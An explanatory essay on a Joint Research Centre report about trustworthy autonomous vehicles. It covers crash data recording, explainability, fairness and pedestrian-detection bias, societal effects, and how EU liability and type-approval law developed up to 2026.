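The pressure to keep data is even stronger after a crash, when investigators need to know what the car detected and why it acted as it did. Cars already carry event data recorders, which continuously overwrite a few measurements, such as speed, and save them when triggered by an event such as a collision. A newer type for automated driving also records whether the system or the person was in charge, but neither type can show how the software interpreted the car's surroundings.

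For that, the car would have to log its sensor data and the state of its AI systems. Fernández Llorca and Gómez estimate that the sensors produce between 3 and 40 gigabits a second, or about 1.4 to 19 terabytes an hour (the upper figure should be 18). At the top rate, a robotaxi driving ten hours a day would produce 180 terabytes of data a day. They therefore propose "smart" recording, which keeps only potentially interesting scenes, such as interactions with other road users.

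This has two problems. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it has no interaction to record. A collision would still trigger the recorder, but a near miss that engineers could learn a lot from might leave no trace. The scenes worth keeping are also the ones with people in them, so better records mean more personal data. Even logs meant only for investigating crashes resemble the dashcam that the Board objected to. The report notes that carmakers have seen a conflict between continuous recording and privacy rules, but it doesn't propose how long to keep the logs or who may look at them.

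Investigators also need to trace a fault back through the car's development. Engineers make this possible by linking each requirement to its design, code and tests. The electronic control units of a conventional car may involve about 100,000 such items, and those of an autonomous vehicle up to 10 million. Machine learning increases the number of links and makes them harder to draw. No line of code defines a pedestrian, and because training involves randomness and trial and error, repeating it may not produce the same model.

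Fernández Llorca and Gómez define an explanation in relation to its audience, and they name three audiences: road users inside and outside the car, developers, and a group that includes approval authorities, insurers and accident investigators. If a car stops behind a parked delivery van, the passenger may only want to know that it is waiting for the courier. A developer wants to know which part of the image led the software to predict that the courier would step out, and an approval authority wants to know whether the car would also have stopped for a courier in dark clothes. A full account of the network's calculations would satisfy none of them, and a simple sentence might satisfy the passenger but give the authority nothing to check.

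Some methods build models that people can understand from the start, while others add an explanation to an opaque model afterwards. For example, a 2018 method by Bojarski and colleagues highlights the parts of a camera image that matter for steering. In the same year, Kim and colleagues generated written descriptions of a car's actions together with similar highlights. Explanations added afterwards may sound convincing without matching what the model did, which is a more serious problem in a safety test than for a passenger.

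The research was also uneven. Omeiza and colleagues, whose 2021 review the report relies on, found less work on explaining how a car locates itself, and little on how it controls its movements. For route and manoeuvre planning, Fernández Llorca and Gómez found methods from robotics that nobody had yet applied to driving. Yet their own examples of what passengers would ask about are a sudden stop, an unexpected route and a tight lane change, which mostly concern planning.

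### Equal safety and the child at the kerb

The best-known debate about fairness in self-driving cars concerns crashes in which the car must hit someone. The Moral Machine, an online survey in the form of a game, collected more than 40 million answers about who should die in such cases. Fernández Llorca and Gómez reject programming cars to follow the majority, because a car would have to estimate people's "social value" from their appearance, which is discrimination by design. They follow Germany's ethics commission, which would let a car damage property or harm animals to save a person but would forbid it to choose between people by age, sex or any other personal trait.

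They also object that such dilemmas hardly ever occur and that the publicity misled people into thinking cars are programmed to hit certain victims. Rarity alone does not settle the matter, because a large fleet will regularly encounter rare events. The stronger objection is that a majority's preference for saving some people does not make it fair to hit the others.

The Commission's expert group reached a similar position, although its chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, had helped to launch the Moral Machine. Santoni de Sio (2021), the group's rapporteur, describes in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* how it moved the question from the crash itself to the distribution of risk beforehand. In ordinary traffic, a car constantly shifts small risks between people. When it gives a cyclist more room, it moves closer to oncoming cars. The group would accept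 the outcome of a dilemma if the car had followed sound principles up to that point and could not reasonably have avoided the dilemma.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez want all road users to be equally safe in ordinary driving. They argue that a car must therefore drive differently near different people. They give the example of a child at the kerb, who is more likely than an adult to run into the road. The numbers below are invented and far higher than the risks on a real street.

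| | Adult, car at 50 km/h | Child, car at 50 km/h | Child, car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stepping out | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of serious injury after stepping out | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Overall risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

A car that treats a child and an adult alike exposes the child to ten times the risk. If it slows to 30 km/h for the child, the risks are equal. The car uses age only to predict what will happen, not to judge whose life is worth more. This distinction is sound, and it explains why "Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" can forbid the use of age in a dilemma but recommend it a few seconds earlier.

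Equal risk should not be the only aim, though. If the car drove at 30 km/h past adults too, their risk would fall to 1 in 10,000. They would then be safer than the children, and the children would be no worse off. There may be good reasons not to slow down for every adult, such as journey times, but keeping the risks equal isn't one of them.

The expert group had proposed comparing the harm each category of road user suffers with the time they spend on the road. If cyclists suffer far more than their share, policy makers could require cars to slow down or leave more space near them. Fernández Llorca and Gómez distance themselves from this proposal because they fear that people would see it as placing a higher value on the safety of vulnerable road users. They would have the car correct only for inequalities that result from how people behave.

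The distinction is hard to maintain. An older pedestrian might behave like the adult in the table but be frailer, so that stepping out leads to serious injury in 40% of cases instead of 20%. At 50 km/h, the older person's risk would be 1 in 500, twice the other adult's. If equal safety means an equal risk of serious injury, the car has to slow down because of frailty alone. It can ignore frailty only if safety means the chance of being hit, however badly, and few people who care about road safety would accept that definition.

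The two positions are also closer than the report suggests. The expert group expressly denied giving cyclists' safety greater value, and it also recommended extra caution near young children because they are less predictable. Santoni de Sio explains that the aim was to give vulnerable people the same level of safety as others. The group also set the conditions that the car must be able to recognise these people reliably and that the total harm to any other category must not rise.

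Human drivers cause much of the harm in today's statistics, and a driverless car that was equally safe for everyone would leave that harm in place. To even out the total risk, the car would have to be safer for cyclists than for other people. The worry that this values people unequally has some force, although a cyclist could reply that their total risk is what matters to them.

### Bias in pedestrian detection

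A car can slow down for children only if it detects them. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite a 2019 study by Brandao, which found that detectors from the Caltech Pedestrian Detection Benchmark, a standard test for such software, missed children more often than adults and female pedestrians more often than male ones. Also in 2019, Wilson and colleagues used part of BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, to compare results by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. Leading object detectors had lower precision for people with darker skin.

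The report gives the direction of these differences but not their size, nor whether they were larger than chance would produce. The precision result is also hard to interpret, because precision normally means the share of detections that are correct, and a false alarm triggered by a shadow cannot be assigned to a skin type. How often the detector misses pedestrians matters most for their safety, so the skin-tone result does not translate directly into a difference in danger.

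On the invented street, a difference in miss rates could put children at much higher risk than adults. Suppose the detector misses 5% of adults and 10% of children. When it misses someone, the car continues at 50 km/h, and 80% of those who step out are seriously injured. The adult's overall risk rises slightly, to about 1 in 870. The child's rises to about 1 in 200, more than four times the adult's, even though the car slows down for every child it detects.

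Equal miss rates would not solve this. If the detector missed 5% of children, the same as for adults, a child's risk would still be about 1 in 340, because an undetected child is more likely to run out. A car could therefore pass a test that compares only miss rates and still be much more dangerous for children than for adults. Lowering the detection threshold would help children but cause more false braking.

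Fernández Llorca and Gómez call both studies preliminary and note that neither covers cyclists, motorcyclists, wheelchair users, or software that predicts movement instead of just detecting people. A prediction model trained mostly in one country may wrongly predict how people cross the road in another. Checking for such bias requires images labelled by age, sex or skin tone, which is another reason developers want de-identification to preserve these traits.

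Automated vehicles can also be unfair to passengers. Speech and face recognition may work less well for some of them, and the report found no research on bias in these systems inside automated vehicles. It also describes a hypothetical service that sells safety above the legal minimum to those who can pay. Driverless cars could let many disabled people travel more freely, but at the time, designs for accessible controls existed only as concepts.

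### Traffic, energy and jobs

The wider effects depend on how people use the vehicles. Most studies in the report expect more vehicle-kilometres, because driverless cars would make empty trips and carry people who cannot drive today, who alone could add up to 14%. Shared rides and less searching for parking would reduce the distance driven. Smoother driving could cut fuel use by up to 20%, and driving in close convoys by 10–25%, but roof-mounted sensors can raise consumption by as much as 25%. A 20% saving per kilometre disappears if total distance grows by 25%, and in most of the estimates Fernández Llorca and Gómez reviewed, the possible increase in energy use was much larger than the possible saving. They expect no job losses up to Level 3, where someone still has to sit at the wheel. At Level 4 one operator could supervise several vehicles, so they expect fewer transport jobs, though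 the loss may be smaller than people fear because delivery drivers also do work that is harder to automate. New jobs in control centres may be in other places and require digital skills, so lorry drivers may need retraining to get them.

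## Accountability, liability and what EU law took up

Outsiders may need to examine a driverless car before it goes on sale, to check that it is safe, and after a crash, to find out what went wrong. Fernández Llorca and Gómez connect these tasks in their short chapter on accountability. An auditor and an injured person's lawyer need much the same records and expertise, and neither can easily get them.

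### Who can check the car

The AI HLEG wanted independent auditors, as well as the company's own, to examine safety-critical AI. Fernández Llorca and Gómez agree, but point out that few people know how to audit such systems. Auditors also need very detailed information, which manufacturers want to protect as trade secrets. Fernández Llorca and Gómez call for a definition of the minimum information an auditor must receive, and expect internal audits to be crucial in the early stages.

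Secrecy is probably a smaller obstacle to external audits than the shortage of experts, since approval authorities already handle confidential designs and auditors can sign confidentiality agreements. Internal audits are a weak substitute because the auditors work for the company whose product they are checking.

After a crash, victims or their insurers lack the evidence they need to prove that the car was defective or its manufacturer at fault, and that this caused the harm. The report says that shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer would make these liability systems "more victim friendly" but would require major changes to national and EU law. It does not specify how far the burden should shift.

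### One pedestrian under the old rules

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h at night when a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead. A car that reacts within half a second and brakes hard on a dry road would stop in about 21 metres. The taxi does not brake and badly injures her. A shop's security camera records the collision.

In 2021 she had up to three ways to claim compensation, which the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) describes. The easiest was strict liability, under which a vehicle's owner or operator pays even if nobody was careless. She would have to prove only that the taxi was involved in the accident. But strict liability depends on national law, so its scope varies between countries.

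Where it did not cover her, she could try to prove that somebody was at fault. The taxi had no driver, so she would have to show that the company that ran it, or one that built it, had been careless.

She could also sue the manufacturer under the 1985 Product Liability Directive. She would have to prove that the taxi was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, for example through a software update, or that nobody could have discovered it at the time of sale. If she sued the supplier of the detection software instead, the supplier could argue that software was not a "product".

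In many cases she would not need to prove anything about the software, because the taxi's compulsory motor insurance would pay. The insurer could then sue the manufacturer to recover the money. Fernández Llorca and Gómez mention this only in a footnote, but it weakens their argument. Sympathy for victims is a poor reason to make claims easier for insurers, who have lawyers, engineers and experience of similar cases. A better reason is that if insurers cannot recover the money, vehicle owners pay for manufacturers' mistakes through their premiums, and manufacturers have less incentive to prevent those mistakes.

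### What an expert could prove

The two researchers who wrote the report returned to the problem with three colleagues in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022). They examined what an expert could prove after an accident, even with full access to the documentation and logs. They left out autonomous vehicles because motor insurance covers them, and instead used invented accidents involving a street-cleaning robot, a delivery drone and a classroom robot for autistic children.

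In the first example, the cleaning robot hits a pram parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. There are many possible explanations:

- The robot's vision software mistook the pram for part of the banner.
- Vandals put stickers on the banner that confused the software.
- Someone jammed the sensors or hacked the robot.
- An update made the robot ignore objects it was less sure about, to reduce false alarms.
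- The operator failed to install an available fix, or the person monitoring the robots was not paying attention.

An expert could check whether the pram was on the robot's list of detected objects and whether the raw sensor data looked normal. This might show that the robot failed to detect the pram, but not why. It would not rule out other causes, such as the pram rolling into the robot because nobody had put the brake on. The drone could be harder to investigate, because a single neural network might turn its sensor data directly into rotor commands, leaving no list of objects to check. The manufacturer could also show that the same machine would have worked correctly in slightly different light or weather.

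Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should ease the burden of proof, but leave open how. They argue convincingly, with examples, that experts often cannot explain why a neural network failed, but a victim may not need that explanation. The European Commission used the same robot and pram in its impact assessment and was more optimistic about a claim against the manufacturer of the finished robot. It thought that proving the robot unsafe "should not be difficult" when it had crashed into a stationary pram, and that it did not matter whether the mechanics, the software or the data were to blame.

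The two assessments differ partly because the study assumes the worst case, in which the victim sues the suppliers of individual AI components and has to show which component failed. The manufacturer's evidence that the robot works in better light might also count against the manufacturer, since a court could conclude that a safe robot should not depend on good lighting.

The taxi case is harder than the case of the parked pram, because even a good car cannot avoid everyone who steps into the road. The security video suggests that the taxi had room to stop. The manufacturer could argue that the sensors had no clear view of the pedestrian until later, and it has the logs that would settle the matter. As of 2022, according to the Commission, no court had dealt with these problems, partly because most of the products concerned were not yet on the market.

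### The proposal that failed

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, alongside a new Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken an AI Act duty meant to prevent the kind of harm in question, the court would have presumed a causal link unless the company disproved it.

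In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI and suggested completely reversing the burden of proof for claims based on fault. The European Commission preferred presumptions that a company could rebut, because it considered them more proportionate and easier to fit into national law. It postponed the question of strict liability to a later review.

The proposal then stalled while legislators finished the AI Act. A 2024 study for the Parliament recommended replacing the proposed directive with a wider law on software liability, but in May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. By then the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The official notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's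 *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

If the pedestrian has to prove fault, she therefore still depends on national law. This matters less if she can claim under strict liability or sue over a defective product.

### The same claim under the new directive

The product liability proposal did become law, as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If the taxi was already on the market by then, the 1985 rules apply no matter when it crashes. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, so courts could still receive new claims under the old rules in late 2036.

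If the taxi is newer, the woman, or an insurer that has taken over her claim, can start by asking for the logs. They need enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the security video may be enough. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can require it to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. The court must consider trade secrets, but it can protect them with confidentiality measures. This is a workable answer to the conflict between scrutiny and secrecy that the report described for audits, although it only helps after an injury.

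The court presumes that the taxi was defective if the manufacturer withholds the evidence, or if she shows either that the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm or that an obvious malfunction injured her in ordinary use. Her lawyer would argue that driving into a visible person without braking is an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer would reply that a rare detection error at night is not obvious, and the courts will have to decide.

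The claimant has another option if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both. The court must then presume whichever of these she shows to be likely. How much this helps depends on the country's usual standard of proof. In Ireland, a claimant normally only has to show that something is more likely than not, so the presumption adds little. In Germany, judges ordinarily have to be convinced, so it could make a large difference.

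Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. A collision is typical of a failure to detect pedestrians, so the claimant should easily meet this condition.

The directive therefore gives her access to evidence and makes her case easier to prove, but it stops short of the reversal of the burden of proof that the report had favoured. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link unless a presumption applies, and the manufacturer can rebut any presumption. The manufacturer can also ask the court to reduce her compensation if she stepped into the road carelessly.

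The disclosure rules are also limited to evidence that the manufacturer has. The selective recording that the report proposed might leave out evidence a claimant needs, and a missing record does not by itself create a presumption of defect.

### Updates and unknown risks

Unlike the old directive, the new one expressly counts software as a product, so the supplier of the detection software can no longer argue that software isn't a product. The carmaker can't escape liability by showing that the defect came from a later update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety.

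It also partly answers the question of when an update is "substantial", which "Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" left open. If product safety rules set a threshold, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. This definition is for liability claims and does not determine when an approval authority should retest a car, but it shows that legislators can define the term without referring to the inner workings of a neural network.

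Fernández Llorca and Gómez had also worried about risks that nobody knows of when a car is made. They wanted costs divided fairly between manufacturers and the consumers and injured people. The new directive keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but it also takes account of what becomes known while the manufacturer still controls the product. If researchers found in 2029 that a type of detector misses people in reflective clothing, a carmaker that still updated the software could hardly use that defence after a crash in 2030, even if it had sold the car in 2027.

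Member states can hold manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. They may keep existing rules that do so, or introduce new ones for specific product categories if the new rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. The same crash could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not in another, despite the report's call for harmonisation.

### Approval rules for driverless vehicles

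Fernández Llorca and Gómez had hoped mainly to influence type-approval. In their 2022 policy brief for the Joint Research Centre, they urged the EU to go beyond "classic requirements of safety and robustness" and include the other requirements for trustworthy AI. They expected later vehicle rules to be consistent with the AI Act. The next set of approval rules was already on its way, so their advice mostly concerned the rules that would follow it.

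The European Commission adopted those approval rules in August 2022 as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. They were the first in the world for the type-approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles, according to *Implementation of EU 2022/1426*, a report on how to put them into practice. Member states also have to adapt their national laws, so a company with an approved driverless taxi could still be unable to run a service with it in some countries.

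The 2022 rules allowed driverless vehicles only for specific uses and in small series, which limits how many of each type can be registered. Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019*, an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, quotes the Commission's explanation of this limit. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules, adding detailed requirements for cars that park themselves with nobody inside, as ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership, explains in *New EU rules for automated valet parking*. A separate EU act allows cars with such systems to be approved in unlimited numbers. These changes did not remove the limit for driverless taxis in city traffic.

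The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted a wider regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, in June 2026. It covers automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the text published by GlobalAutoRegs. It was not yet in force in early December 2026, because under the UN agreement a new regulation cannot take effect until at least six months after countries receive formal notice.

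The AI Act affects vehicles only indirectly. Article 2(2) and Section B of Annex I exclude them from the direct application of its requirements for high-risk AI. Under Article 109, the Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for automated vehicles. The requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. "Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" was broadly right to expect a link with the AI Act, but a duty to take the requirements into account is weaker than a duty to comply with them, and leaves the Commission room to adapt them.

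### The seven requirements in the vehicle rules

The main EU rules for automated vehicles are Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 and the 2022 implementing regulation. They cover the AI HLEG's seven requirements very unevenly.

| Requirement | Covered? | What the vehicle rules contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Partly | Monitoring of backup drivers; rules for remote operators | Users' sense of control |
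| Robustness and safety | Yes | Normal and dangerous traffic, system failures, safe stops, cybersecurity | An agreed figure for how safe is safe enough |
| Privacy and data governance | Partly | Anonymised data in crash recorders | Specific rules for images of passers-by, which the GDPR covers in general terms |
| Transparency | Partly | Data recording; safety information for other road users | A general duty to explain the AI's decisions |
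| Fairness | Partly | A ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics | Tests for unequal detection of different groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No | Nothing specific to automated driving | Effects on traffic, energy use and jobs |
| Accountability | Partly | Audits of the manufacturer's safety management; reporting of safety problems in service | Compensation, which liability law covers |

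The rules cover fairness, for example, only in part. They address unavoidable crashes, which are rare, but not unequal detection, which matters on every trip.

Some of these gaps could narrow if the Commission follows the AI Act closely in future vehicle rules. For example, the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias and to design the systems so that people can interpret their output. Following the Act would not fill the gap on society and the environment, because its high-risk requirements do not deal with traffic, energy use or jobs.

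### Influence or resemblance

The overlap between the report and these laws is not evidence that one led to the other. Easing the burden of proof was already being discussed in 2019, when the Commission's expert group on liability described how hard it would be for victims to prove a defect in AI. The ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics resembles the report's position, but the report took that position from Germany's ethics commission, whose work legislators could have read directly.

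There is better evidence of contact between the Joint Research Centre and the people who drafted the liability proposals. The European Commission credits AI experts from the Centre with helping to develop the accident scenarios in its impact assessment, including the robot and the pram. The Commission's justice department led that work, and three of its staff had reviewed the 2021 report. Fernández Llorca and colleagues thank one of them, Bernd Bertelmann, in their liability study. These links make it likely that the drafters knew the report, but don't show that they changed anything because of it. The impact assessment also supported the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew.

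The report's clearest documented use is in research. AI4CCAM, an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI for automated driving, drew on it for its methodology.
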